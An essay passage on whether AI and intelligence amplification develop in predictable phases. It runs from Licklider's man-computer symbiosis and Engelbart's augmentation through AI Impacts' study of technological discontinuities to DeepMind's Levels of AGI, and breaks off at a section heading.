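# Do AI and intelligence amplification develop in predictable phases?

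## What it means to say that AI develops in phases

Intelligence amplification (IA) is the use of technology to increase what human minds can do. Writers who contrast the two use artificial intelligence (AI) to mean the project of building a machine that thinks on its own. For example, a spreadsheet that helps an accountant keep the books is IA, while a program that keeps them without an accountant is AI.

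Many writers have placed AI and intelligence amplification in a sequence, in which computers first assist people, then work as their partners, then work alone, and then improve themselves. This is a phase model, a claim that development passes through distinct periods in a set order, each with its own identifying features. If such a model were true, anyone who could tell which period the world was in would know what came next and might have some warning of it. But writers use words like "stage" and "era" to make several different claims, and evidence for one often does not support the others.

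### Two projects, or two periods of one

In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, the engineer Douglas Engelbart (1962) gave an early and full account of IA. He defined its aim as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and derive solutions. His example was an architect working at a screen three feet across, with a computer as his "clerk". The architect decides on the layout, while the computer draws the excavation, recalls the specifications, and calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. Engelbart attributed the extra intelligence to the whole system of the person and their language, tools, methods and training, not to a rise in the architect's native intelligence.

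AI took its name from the proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. In its opening, reprinted in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, the organisers conjectured that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence exactly enough for a machine to simulate it. They hoped to find out how machines might use language, form abstractions and solve problems that only humans then solved. They also hoped to find out how machines might "improve themselves", so the last phase in the usual sequence was a goal from the start.

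For decades IA and AI were rivals in practice. In the 1960s John McCarthy, who co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, helped set up an AI laboratory at Stanford while Engelbart set up his Augmentation Research Center nearby. The journalist John Markoff, in an interview for Robohub's *Turning the lens on robotics reporting* (2016), described the two as opposed projects that gave rise to two research communities that do not really speak to each other. Funding also divided them. Grudin (2009), in *AI and HCI*, found that research in human–computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, flourished during the "AI winters", when sponsors lost patience with AI, and moved slowly when AI was in favour.

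If IA and AI are rivals, neither has to come first. In any year, an engineer can use the available machines to extend a worker's abilities or to replace the worker. Markoff was drawn to the subject because it puzzled him that the same technologies do both.

The projects were never fully separate, however. Engelbart credited the term "intelligence amplifier" to the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, began by comparing the amplification of intelligence to the way engines amplify physical power. A workman with a thousand horsepower commands ten thousand times the power of his own muscles, and the same ratio applied to an ordinary mind would give an IQ of a million. To see how a machine might do this, Ashby treated intelligence as the selection of a right answer from all the possible ones. A man who chooses which of two plumbers to telephone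 makes a one-bit selection, since one bit is one halving of the possibilities. His choice then leads his secretary to find that plumber's number among 50,000 others, which is a much larger selection of 15.6 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 50,000).

Ashby proposed putting a machine in the secretary's place. People would state the conditions a solution must meet, such as a limit on unemployment and a floor under family incomes, and the machine would search until it found an arrangement that met them. The designer would have nothing more to do after building it. Ashby meant such a machine for problems "beyond the human intellect", so his intelligence amplifier was also an artificial intelligence with a human setting the goal. On this view, whether a device counts as IA or AI depends on how much of the selecting people leave to it. If that share grows as machines improve, IA and AI are the early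 and late parts of one process.

### Licklider's interim

The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider arranged them in that way in 1960, two years before he took charge of the computing office at ARPA, the US defence research agency, from which he funded much early work on AI. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) takes its title from biology. The fig tree needs a particular insect to pollinate it, and the insect's larva lives and feeds inside the tree, so neither can do without the other. Licklider hoped that people and computers would work together about as closely. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results. Computers would turn the hypotheses into models, test the models against data, and do the clerical work that fills the time between decisions. He had some reason to think that the clerical share was large. In 1957 he kept a record of his own working hours and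 found that he spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by finding information, calculating and plotting graphs, though he admitted that he was the only person in the sample.

Licklider expected the partnership between people and computers to be temporary. To avoid arguing with AI enthusiasts, he conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. Before then, he expected "a fairly long interim" in which people and computers would make the main intellectual advances together. He based its length on the work of a study group on Air Force research, which had estimated that it would be 1980 before machines alone could do much thinking or problem solving of military significance. Licklider calculated that this left about five years to develop symbiosis and 15 years to use it, but he added, "The 15 may be 10 or 500."

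Farooq and Grudin (2017), in *Paradigm shift from Human Computer Interaction to Integration*, read Licklider's passage as a forecast of three phases. The first is human–computer interaction, in which a computer responds to a command and waits for the next one. The second is symbiosis, and the third is ultra-intelligent machines. Licklider was confident of this order but had very little idea of the dates.

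### What "developmental" adds

We can know the order in which stages will happen without knowing when they will happen. A fertilised frog egg divides until it is a hollow ball of cells. The ball folds inward and forms layers, and then a strip of the outer layer rolls up into the tube that becomes the brain and spinal cord. Every normal frog embryo goes through these stages in this order. Colder water slows the process and warmer water speeds it up, but the order stays the same. A process is developmental if it would follow the same course when repeated, as the growth of each new embryo does.

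The claim that AI develops in phases is stronger than the claim that it follows a trend. The price of a calculation has fallen for decades, but that trend has no stages, and much of it might be due to decisions that particular firms and governments would make differently if history were repeated.

A classification is a weaker claim than a theory of phases, because it sorts things into kinds without saying that one kind gives way to another. Licklider's paper classifies systems as machines that extend a person's arm or eye, partnerships, and automated systems in which people fill the gaps. All three could be in use at the same place and time. Calling them phases adds the claim that one gives way to another, and calling them developmental phases adds the claim that this would happen again.

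This is hard to show for AI because computing has only one history, whereas embryologists can study thousands of frogs. An order seen only once may be a law or an accident. Defenders of the comparison with embryos, such as the futurist John Smart, have to look for repetition within that history, for instance in inventions that several people made independently. Each trade might also go through the sequence in its own time, which would provide something like a sample.

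### Four tests

A complete phase model combines four claims, and each of them needs its own test.

1. Recognisable start: someone has stated a measure, and a value of that measure, at which the phase begins, so that observers who disagree about much else can agree on whether it has begun.
2. Fixed order: wherever the process runs, no later phase arrives before an earlier one, and no phase drops out.
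3. Forecastable timing: the model yields a date, or a range of dates, narrow enough that events could show it to be wrong.
4. Advance warning: something observable changes before a transition, and does not change in the same way when no transition is coming.

A phase model of AI could be useless for predicting dates and still help people know what to watch for. In pregnancy, for example, a doctor can forecast the date of birth months ahead, to within a few weeks. Contractions usually give only hours of warning, but they give it even when the doctor's date was wrong.

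Advance warning matters most where progress might jump. A discontinuity is a single advance that puts a measure far above what its past trend predicted. Researchers measure its size in years of progress at the earlier rate, so an advance equal to thirty years of progress on the old trend is a thirty-year discontinuity. Evidence of discontinuities is not by itself evidence of phases, because a phase can begin without a discontinuity, as adulthood begins without a leap in height, and a discontinuity can occur in the middle of a phase.

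### Licklider's scheme under the tests

Licklider wrote that human-computer symbiosis did not exist in 1960, and that it would require a person to think with a computer as one thinks with a colleague whose competence supplements one's own. He did not say how to tell when it had begun, so later observers could choose their own criteria. He strongly wanted people and computers to draw on the same display, so one could date the phase from Sketchpad, a program Ivan Sutherland wrote in the early 1960s, which Grudin credits with the first graphical user interface. Farooq and Grudin looked for software that acts on its user's behalf while the user is doing something else, and concluded that the era of mere interaction had lasted 50 years. These two reasonable criteria give dates about half a century apart. Farooq and Grudin also describe a continuum from interaction to partnership, so the phase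 may have no exact start date.

The end of the partnership has the same defect, because the Air Force group did not quantify "much thinking." A writer today might mark that end with the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at or above human level across most cognitive work, though definitions differ.

The order holds up better, though Licklider himself qualified it. He reported that automation had already replaced people in some areas, and that the remaining operators mainly did what engineers had found infeasible to automate. Those systems had gone from extending people to largely replacing them, with no partnership in between. The sequence can also run backwards. Markoff described how Toyota, after pushing towards fully automated assembly lines, began to put people back on them because skilled workers suggest improvements, while an automated line stays as it is. Licklider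 claimed only that the *main* intellectual advances would come from people and computers together before they came from machines alone, so neither the control rooms of the 1950s nor Toyota's factories count against him. As a claim about every workplace, the order would have been false when he wrote it. But testing the narrower claim requires deciding which advances are the main ones and who made them.

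The scheme fails on timing in two ways. Its forecast of five years to develop symbiosis was wrong by a factor of ten, by Farooq and Grudin's estimate. Its range of 10 to 500 years for using symbiosis is too wide to be much of a forecast. Counted from 1965, it puts the end of the partnership between 1975 and 2465, and nothing that happens between those years could prove it wrong. Grudin calls the range "breathtaking uncertainty". Still, it compares well with the confidence of some of Licklider's contemporaries. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, wrote in the same year that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

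A milestone can be easy to recognise even when its predicted date is wrong. In the paper, Licklider thought that real partnership by voice would need a machine able to recognise about 2,000 words of clear, dictated speech, and that practically significant speech recognition was perhaps five years away. Anyone could have checked whether a machine met that standard, but the date seems to have been much too early. ARPA ended its large speech-understanding programme in 1975, at a time when, in Grudin's account, the agency's AI ventures had not produced the hoped-for results.

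Licklider offered something like advance warning of symbiosis by listing what had to come first. The list included time-sharing (one computer dividing its time among many users), better memory components, better ways of organising memory, programming languages closer to human ones, and better equipment for input and output. An observer in 1960 could have watched for each, but these conditions could be met long before the partnership they made possible. Grudin writes that ARPA's work on time-sharing had been very successful by the mid-1970s, yet Farooq and Grudin date the start of the partnership to more than thirty years later. They add that the change was invisible when it came, because it lay in what computers do when nobody is interacting with them. Licklider named no sign to watch for of the later passage from partnership to machines alone.

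*A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (Engelbart, 1963) contains a short phase model. People first handled concepts in their heads, then symbols in their heads, then symbols on sand or paper; with the computer they would handle symbols that a machine moves and transforms for them. This order is firmer than Licklider's because nobody can write down a symbol before having symbols. The model has no dates, though, and Engelbart remarked that a thinker who had only mental symbols could not have predicted the bar graph, long division or the card file. Such a person might have been right that some outside aid to thought was coming and still have had no idea what people would do with it. Engelbart therefore asked readers not to take his framework for a detailed prediction.

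## Repeated invention, path dependence and sudden jumps in the history of technology

### Smart's evolutionary developmentalism

The futurist John Smart believes that if history ran again, some technological developments would recur and others would turn out differently. Smart (2015), in *Humanity Rising*, took this distinction from evolutionary developmental biology, which studies how evolution and the growth of embryos affect each other. He calls processes evolutionary if they depend on chance and produce variety, and developmental if they converge on the same structures, in a cycle from seed to adult to reproduction, ageing and death. Identical twins show the effects of both kinds of process. Their fingerprints differ because small accidents in the womb affect the ridges, but each twin normally grows five fingers on each hand.

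Smart uses the term evolutionary developmentalism for the view that some outcomes would recur if history ran again, while others would differ. Applied to computing, this would imply that computers would arrive again, and perhaps machines that think without help, but that the firm selling the first popular home computer would probably have a different name.

Smart's main evidence is convergent evolution, in which separate lineages arrive at similar forms. Octopuses and humans both have camera-like eyes, in which a lens focuses an image onto a retina, though their last common ancestor had no such eye. Humans have a blind spot where the nerve fibres in front of the retina pass through it, while octopuses have none because their fibres run behind the retina. In the Acceleration Studies Foundation's *Articles and Books*, a list with Smart's summaries, he counts convergent evolution as part of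 the "considerable evidence" for his theory. He also expects that science may need several generations to accept the theory, and asks whether the models in an earlier essay are valid or "unsupportable speculation".

Smart limits the theory to systems that can replicate. He claims that the universe as a whole develops predictably only if it is a cycling system that grows up, reproduces and dies. The condition matters because replication explains why embryos develop so regularly. A frog inherits its genes from a long line of frogs that developed successfully, and natural selection has removed most of the variants that disrupted development.

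### A process seen once

Evo Devo Universe, the website of a research community that studies these ideas, lists three ways to recognise a developmental process. Biologists can watch an organism through its life cycle, such as a seed growing into a known kind of plant. They can compare ecosystems and find similar species on different continents. Occasionally they can simulate the causes, as Eric Davidson did for the gene networks that direct a sea urchin's growth.

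None of these works well for technology. No one has watched a technological civilisation go through a life cycle and start again. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper remarked that the most careful study of one caterpillar would not help anyone to predict that it will turn into a butterfly. We can predict it because people have watched other caterpillars do so. A simulation would need rules for how one invention leads to another, and nobody knows those rules in anything like the detail that Davidson had for sea urchins.

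The remaining option is comparison. Copied machines and the countries that industrialised one after another, which Smart could cite, are poor substitutes for separate embryos because latecomers borrow from those who went before. Borrowing can let a country skip a stage, as many did when they adopted mobile phones without ever building landlines to most homes. It also means that when two countries pass through the same stages, one may have imitated the other.

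The Americas provide the closest thing to a second run of technological history. For thousands of years people there had no regular contact with Eurasia, and they too developed farming, cities and, in Mesoamerica, writing. This supports Smart's claim that some broad features recur. It gives much weaker support to a fixed order, because the Maya wrote books and calculated the movements of Venus without iron tools or wheeled transport, and the Inca governed an empire without writing as Eurasians knew it. The comparison also ends in the sixteenth century, long before computers, so it provides no evidence on whether people and machines must become partners before machines work alone.

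The first of the four tests, that a phase should have a recognisable start, has a further problem. Evo Devo Universe concedes that scholars' choice of transitions when dividing history into periods can be arbitrary and greatly influences the patterns they find. A historian of technology has to decide which events count as transitions before saying when a phase starts, whereas an embryologist can point to the moment when the hollow ball of cells folds inward.

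### Inventions that people made more than once

Technology has only one history, but many inventions and discoveries in it were made more than once. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 that two or more people made independently, most of them taken from histories of science. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, four observers found sunspots in 1611, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed descriptions of the telephone within hours of each other. By 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton had 261 examples, according to a passage by the writer Brian Potter in (Roughly) Daily (2025). Merton noticed that scholars had been rediscovering this pattern since at least the early nineteenth century.

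In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton gave the usual explanation, that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned to the problem. The steamboat, for example, required boats and steam engines, and several people combined them once both existed.

Repeated independent invention is good evidence for one kind of fixed order, in which the later invention contains the earlier one. Some steps in a phase model of AI follow this order. For example, self-improvement cannot be the first phase, because a machine that improves AI systems needs AI systems to improve. But a machine that works alone does not contain a human partner in the way that a steamboat contains a steam engine. It might still have to come after human-machine partnership, if engineers could learn how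 to replace the person only by watching the partnership at work. Showing this would take evidence other than a list of independent inventions.

The same list is much weaker evidence about timing. Mendel presented his results on heredity in 1865, and three botanists independently arrived at some of the same results in 1900. Archimedes and the Flemish engineer Simon Stevin, who share an entry for the principle of hydrostatics, lived some eighteen centuries apart. Ogburn thought that the aeroplane had to wait for a light, powerful engine, but he could not say why it came when it did and not ten years earlier. (Roughly) Daily, citing a history by Joan Bromberg, reports that the scientific and technical ingredients of the maser, the microwave forerunner of the laser, existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes thought of combining them. An invention's prerequisites determine its earliest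 possible date, but the actual date may be much later.

The economist Matt Clancy doubts that lists of repeated discoveries can show how much of technology is inevitable, even in this loose sense, because nobody has made a matching list of things that only one person discovered. In *How common is independent discovery?* he looked for studies that also counted work that nobody duplicated. Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics in 1966, and 1.2 per cent said that someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If the average respondent was halfway through a project, the chance of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5 per cent. In structural biology, where nearly every team deposits its protein models in one database, Hill and Stein found more than one team at work on 2.9 per cent of proteins.

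Clancy then used such figures to estimate how likely an idea is to stay unpublished if its discoverer gives up. If there is a 3 per cent chance each year that somebody else publishes it, the chance that nobody does in 20 years is 54 per cent (0.97^20). With a 2 per cent chance, it is 67 per cent. He warns that this treats the chance as constant and all ideas as equally attractive, and he concludes that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big. Phase models are about big milestones that many people pursue, so the low average is weaker evidence against them than it might seem.

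Wars and politics have occasionally separated groups of scientists for long enough to show whether their research diverges. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, whose work Clancy describes, compared the titles of scientific papers from the two sides of the First World War. The titles grew less alike each year until the war ended. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians built up whole fields that Americans hardly touched. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, was stumped by a problem for 20 years and asked everyone in America who might help, then found that Soviet researchers had worked extensively on such problems. Both sides were still doing recognisable modern mathematics, but separation changed which results they had, at least over a few decades. This fits Smart's picture of a predictable outline with unpredictable contents, though a forecast of the outline may leave out most of what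 people want to know.

### Lock-in and the AI winters

Economists call a process path dependent when small early events have large and lasting effects on its outcome. Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) uses the typewriter keyboard as an example. Typing schools taught the QWERTY layout because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout. As a result, whether another layout was better had little effect on which one people used.

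W. Brian Arthur modelled the idea in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In a simple version, customers arrive one at a time, each equally likely to prefer machine A or machine B, and each valuing their favourite 10 points more than the other. A machine also gains one point for every person who already uses it. At first everybody buys their favourite. Once A leads by more than 10 users, however, even customers who prefer B do better with A, so everyone buys A from then on. The lead goes up and down at random until one machine is more than 10 users ahead. This is certain to happen, and takes 121 customers on average, but nobody can know in advance which machine will win.

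In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed David's example, arguing that the evidence for a better keyboard was poor. If they are right, typists lost little by using QWERTY, but the order of its letters was still an accident that nobody could have deduced from the technology of 1870.

Path dependence makes the details of a technology hard to predict, but it may not affect the broad sequence. Typewriters would have had some kind of keyboard, whatever its layout. Whether phases are predictable therefore depends on whether they are broad features, like having a keyboard, or details, like the position of the letter Q. The shift from partnership to autonomous machines could be either. If businesses, schools and laws had grown up around tools that need a skilled user, replacing the user might have stayed unprofitable long after it became possible. The customers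 Arthur describes behave similarly when they keep buying the machine that others already own.

Chance also affected AI's development through the AI winters, when sponsors lost patience with the field. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's science funders that AI had fallen far short of its promises, and they withdrew much of their support. ARPA also cut its AI spending in the 1970s. Funding returned in the early 1980s for expert systems, programs that applied rules gathered from human specialists, but disappeared again when these systems proved brittle and costly to maintain.

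This downturn slowed the spread of an important method called backpropagation, which trains a neural network by tracing errors in the output back through the network to correct the connections that caused them. Paul Werbos described it in his doctoral thesis in 1974. Several others worked it out independently in the mid-1980s, but it became widely known only after David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published it in 1986, about twelve years after Werbos's thesis. Backpropagation would fit well in Ogburn and Thomas's list, since it would have been hard to stop people from finding it.

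A defender of Smart could compare the AI winters to cold water, which slows a frog egg's development without changing the order of its stages. The comparison is fair because no winter caused a later phase to arrive before an earlier one. But embryologists can predict the delay from the water's temperature, while nobody can predict how much AI will slow when sponsors lose patience, so a phase model that gets the order right can still be wrong about the dates by decades.

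### Popper's argument, and the reply from trends

Popper had a more general objection to this kind of prediction. *The Poverty of Historicism* attacks the belief that history follows laws or rhythms that social scientists could discover and use to predict its course. A developmental theory of technology is a belief of this kind. Popper argues that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that no one can scientifically predict what people will come to know, because stating a future discovery would mean having already made it. He concludes that no one can predict the course of history, at least so far as it depends on new knowledge. Popper thought the argument applied to calculating machines as well as people, since neither could predict their own future results.

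Popper accepted limited social forecasts, such as an economist's prediction of what will happen to prices if a harvest fails. He ruled out forecasting the course of history as a whole, and AI is hard to exempt from his argument because most of its history consists of growing knowledge. Engelbart made a similar point when he observed that a thinker with only mental symbols could not have predicted long division.

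The usual reply is that one can predict how well a technology will perform without knowing what inventions will make it possible. In *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, examined a measure of telecommunications performance called the bandwidth-distance product, which multiplies the amount of information a link can carry by the distance it can carry it. Between 1840 and 2015 engineers went from telegraph wires to optical fibre, yet no single advance put the measure more than ten years ahead of its trend. Someone in 1900 could have extended that trend without knowing what an optical fibre was. Popper's argument does not apply to such forecasts, because making one does not require predicting the content of any discovery.

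Popper argued that trends exist but are not laws, and that they last only as long as the conditions that sustain them. The Royal Navy's largest ships illustrate his point. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that their size grew along an increasingly steep curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s if extended. Instead, by many measures, it took about forty years for anyone to exceed the largest ship of that time. Anyone who extends a trend has to judge whether its causes will persist, and the trend alone doesn't settle this.

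A trend in a measurement also may not show what AI systems will be able to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares raise this problem in *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Researchers can plot perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text, and extend the line, but nobody could have worked out from it how well a model at a given point would play chess. People had to run the model to find out. Extrapolation can therefore pass the test of forecastable timing for a number but fail it for a phase, unless someone has first established which value of the number marks the phase.

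### How often technology has jumped

Even a trend with a clear meaning is of little use for prediction if the next advance jumps far ahead of it. AI Impacts studied how common such jumps have been, and its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains how the group chose its cases. The researchers asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty and searched Google Images for abrupt graphs, which gave them about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped. They then looked for natural measures that had historical data. They left out contrived measures, such as the number of live fish in Times Square, because these might jump for uninteresting reasons.

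The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a measure had been gaining 2 units a year and then gained 30 at once, the jump was a 15-year discontinuity, because 30 units would have taken 15 years at the old rate. If the last record was five years old, they subtracted those five years, since the trend would have produced some of the gain by then anyway, leaving a ten-year discontinuity. For a measure that grew by a constant percentage, they compared the gain with past percentage growth instead.

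AI Impacts examined 38 trends in 21 areas and found 88 jumps of at least ten years' worth of progress. Of these, 39 were large, meaning at least 100 years' worth. Only 14 of the large jumps were also robust, meaning the earlier trend was clear enough that, in a researcher's judgement, no plausible continuation of it would have reached the new point. Ten events produced those 14 jumps, since one event can affect several trends.

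| Event | Measure | Approximate size in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
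| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

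Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, had at least one large and robust jump. The researchers had looked for trends that were likely to contain jumps, so they describe this share as at best an upper bound for technology in general. Across all the trends, large robust jumps occurred about once every thousand years in any one trend, but accounted for about 14 per cent of total progress. Grace concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common".

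The size of a jump depends heavily on the measure and on the curve fitted to the earlier points. The *Great Eastern* was 400 years ahead of its time on one curve, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if ship size had been growing along the steepening curve of the Royal Navy's fleet. The first Atlantic cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for a message of more than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons released vastly more energy for their weight than any earlier explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. A commenter on *observed patterns around major technological advancements*, a post on the forum LessWrong, thought that people who play down the suddenness of nuclear weapons choose the metric and time window "in order to fit a narrative", but people who want to find a jump can be tempted to do the same.

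Some celebrated inventions hardly changed the trends. Penicillin caused no jump in the trend for American deaths from syphilis. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, turned many researchers towards deep learning. It was only a few years ahead of the trend in the contest's earlier results, though that trend covered just two years. The ratings of the best chess programs rose from 1984 to 2018 without ever jumping more than ten years ahead of their trend. A model that marks phase boundaries by jumps would therefore miss some of the events that historians consider most important.

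Jumps were most common in what AI Impacts calls product features, meaning desirable traits that are not the product's main purpose, such as a ship's size. Trends in these features averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other trends. An AI system's score on one narrow skill is perhaps more like a product feature than a measure of the system's overall usefulness. If so, scores on single tests should jump more often than the overall usefulness of AI.

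### Jumps that someone could have seen coming

A few of these events did give the advance warning that the fourth test requires. The first aeroplanes, in 1903, were not especially fast. The Wright brothers' machine could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of a record-breaking ocean liner in 1909. But aeroplanes could not cross the Atlantic until they could fly some 1,600 miles without stopping. They got faster as their range increased, so when their range became sufficient in 1919, the record speed for an Atlantic crossing jumped by years' worth of improvement at once.

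Missiles followed the same pattern more strictly. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it can reach another continent only if it is travelling at several thousand miles an hour when its engines stop. In the early 1950s, rocket speeds were rising faster than aeroplane speeds, and Grace thinks an observer could plausibly have predicted that delivery speeds would jump when rockets reached intercontinental range. The same method would suit AI. A forecaster would look for an ability that is improving steadily but is not yet useful because the system lacks something else, and then track progress on the missing part.

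The method fails when nobody knows that the new technology is possible. Physicists understood nuclear fission only shortly before governments decided to spend enormous sums on it. Superconductors carry current without resistance when they are cold enough, and physicists took the accepted theory to rule out superconduction above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that reached about that temperature, a jump equal to 26 years of progress at the earlier rate. Another ceramic exceeded 90 kelvin the following year, so anyone who took the first jump seriously had about a year's notice of the larger one.

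This may be a general pattern. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. A jump might therefore be a warning of faster progress, though Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. Such a warning would help people who had missed the start of a new phase recognise that they were in it.

### Would human-level AI arrive in a jump?

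Before finishing this count, AI Impacts examined the reasons for expecting AI to jump as it approached human level. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* found none of them convincing enough to raise the chance above the "extremely low base rate for all technologies", though it treated the question as open. The finished count makes that base rate look somewhat less extreme, but it gives no reason to think AI is more likely to jump than other technologies.

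Human evolution is one reason to think AI might advance suddenly. Humans are far better than chimpanzees at building things and explaining the world, yet the two species separated only recently by evolutionary standards. A small change in brains seems to have had an enormous effect, and a small change in software might do the same. AI Impacts answered that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not for the ability to do physics or build cities, and that early humans may have been only modestly better than their relatives at surviving and reproducing. If evolution had selected for science all along, some animals with chimpanzee-sized brains might have become fairly good at it. The difference between humans and chimpanzees might also come more from language, which lets a group accumulate what its members learn, than from the power of any one brain.

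In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky argued instead that the same history shows additions to the brain kept yielding good returns all the way up to humans, with no sign of a ceiling. His argument about perplexity also bears on AI Impacts' answer. Developers train language models largely to predict text, so, like evolution, they have often selected for one thing and got others. This similarity makes the comparison with human evolution more relevant than it would be if developers had trained directly for every ability they wanted, but it does not show that the other abilities must arrive abruptly.

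Another argument is that intelligence may rest on one simple idea, which someone will find all at once. AI Impacts replied that people have found many simple ideas before, but large jumps have been rare. It responded similarly to the argument that AI will speed up its own development, saying that most feedback loops are slow and short-lived, though the outcome for AI depends on quantities that nobody had measured well.

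Software is also easy to copy, so one human-level system could soon become millions. AI Impacts replied with a comparison to audio players. A programmer who writes a better one can put it on every computer in the world, but those computers already have players that are nearly as good. So copying can only multiply a jump that has already happened. This argument holds only if the system before the first human-level AI is nearly as good and already in wide use. If one laboratory kept a much better system to itself and then released it, the rest of the world would experience a jump even though the laboratory had seen gradual progress.

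A stronger argument for sudden jumps is that gradual improvement can cross a threshold. A boat that gets slightly better each year may suddenly be able to reach the next island. AI Impacts answered with a hypothetical gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets exceed 500 metres a second. Manufacturers who know this will spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed may then jump, but value for money does not, because the new gun costs so much more. Nuclear weapons seem to fit this pattern, with a huge jump in explosive power per kilogram but no clear jump in explosive power per dollar.

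The manufacturers in this story know where the threshold is. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that anybody knows this for AI. If they are right, developers cannot match their spending to the value of crossing the threshold, and the first to cross it may do so cheaply and by surprise. The makers of the 1987 superconductor were in something like that position. But many AI developers are trying many things, and developers who compete in this way tend to find cheap improvements early. The disagreement is largely about how well people can foresee the value of their next improvement, and Yudkowsky and the researcher Paul Christiano have made a bet that bears on it.

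AI Impacts doubted that the human level would act as a threshold. People differ widely in skill, and machines overtake them at different times in different tasks. But a machine needs a minimum level of every skill a job requires before it can do the job alone, and by then it may far exceed people at most of them. A car that can drive safely everywhere might be much better than any human at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could jump on the first day without drivers.

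Intelligence amplification ought to soften a jump of this kind, because people can use most of a machine's strengths long before it can work without them. Drivers already use computers to navigate, for example, so driverless cars will not suddenly improve navigation. AI Impacts noted that speed is an exception. A computer that reacts in a thousandth of a second cannot speed up the reactions of a person who still has to steer. As long as human judgement remains necessary, the pair can go no faster than the human, so the machine's full speed becomes available only once the person is no longer involved.

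## Published stage schemes and whether their order has held

People stop being necessary at different times in different jobs, so anyone who divides AI development into stages has to decide whether the stages describe a single system, a company's products, one line of work or a whole society. Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the researchers Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar, and the research organisation RAND each chose differently, so their schemes have to be tested against different evidence.

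### Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades AI systems by performance (how well a system does a task compared with people) and generality (the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard).

| Level | Performance required | Example of a narrow system |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a program from around 1970 that moved simulated blocks |
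| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, a voice assistant |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | DALL-E 2, an image generator |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo, a program that plays Go |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

A general system gets the grade it reaches on most cognitive tasks, and physical work doesn't count. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged ChatGPT and its rivals competent at short essays and simple coding, but not at mathematics or at getting facts right. They therefore rated these systems "Emerging AGI", the lowest general grade.

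Morris and colleagues specified percentiles but did not list the tasks or fix how many a system must pass. They expected the required share to be very high, though below 100 per cent, and left the design of a test to others. Two observers could therefore accept the definition of Competent AGI and still disagree about whether a system had reached it.

A separate scale describes how people use a system. At the lowest level, people work without AI. At the levels above, AI is in turn a tool for routine parts of a job, a consultant that takes on substantial work when asked, a collaborator on equal terms, an expert that leads while a person guides it, and an agent that works alone. This order follows the familiar path from intelligence amplification to AI, but Morris and colleagues did not claim that people must move along it as systems improve. Greater ability "unlocks" a way of working, and people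 may still prefer an older one. A learner might take driving lessons in an ordinary car long after cars can drive themselves.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision. Its running example keeps the model, tools and user's request the same and varies only the user's role, from operating the agent at every step to merely observing it. If developers can raise or lower one system's autonomy this way, the order in which machines gain abilities does not determine the order in which people hand work over to them.

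### Ranks and sequences

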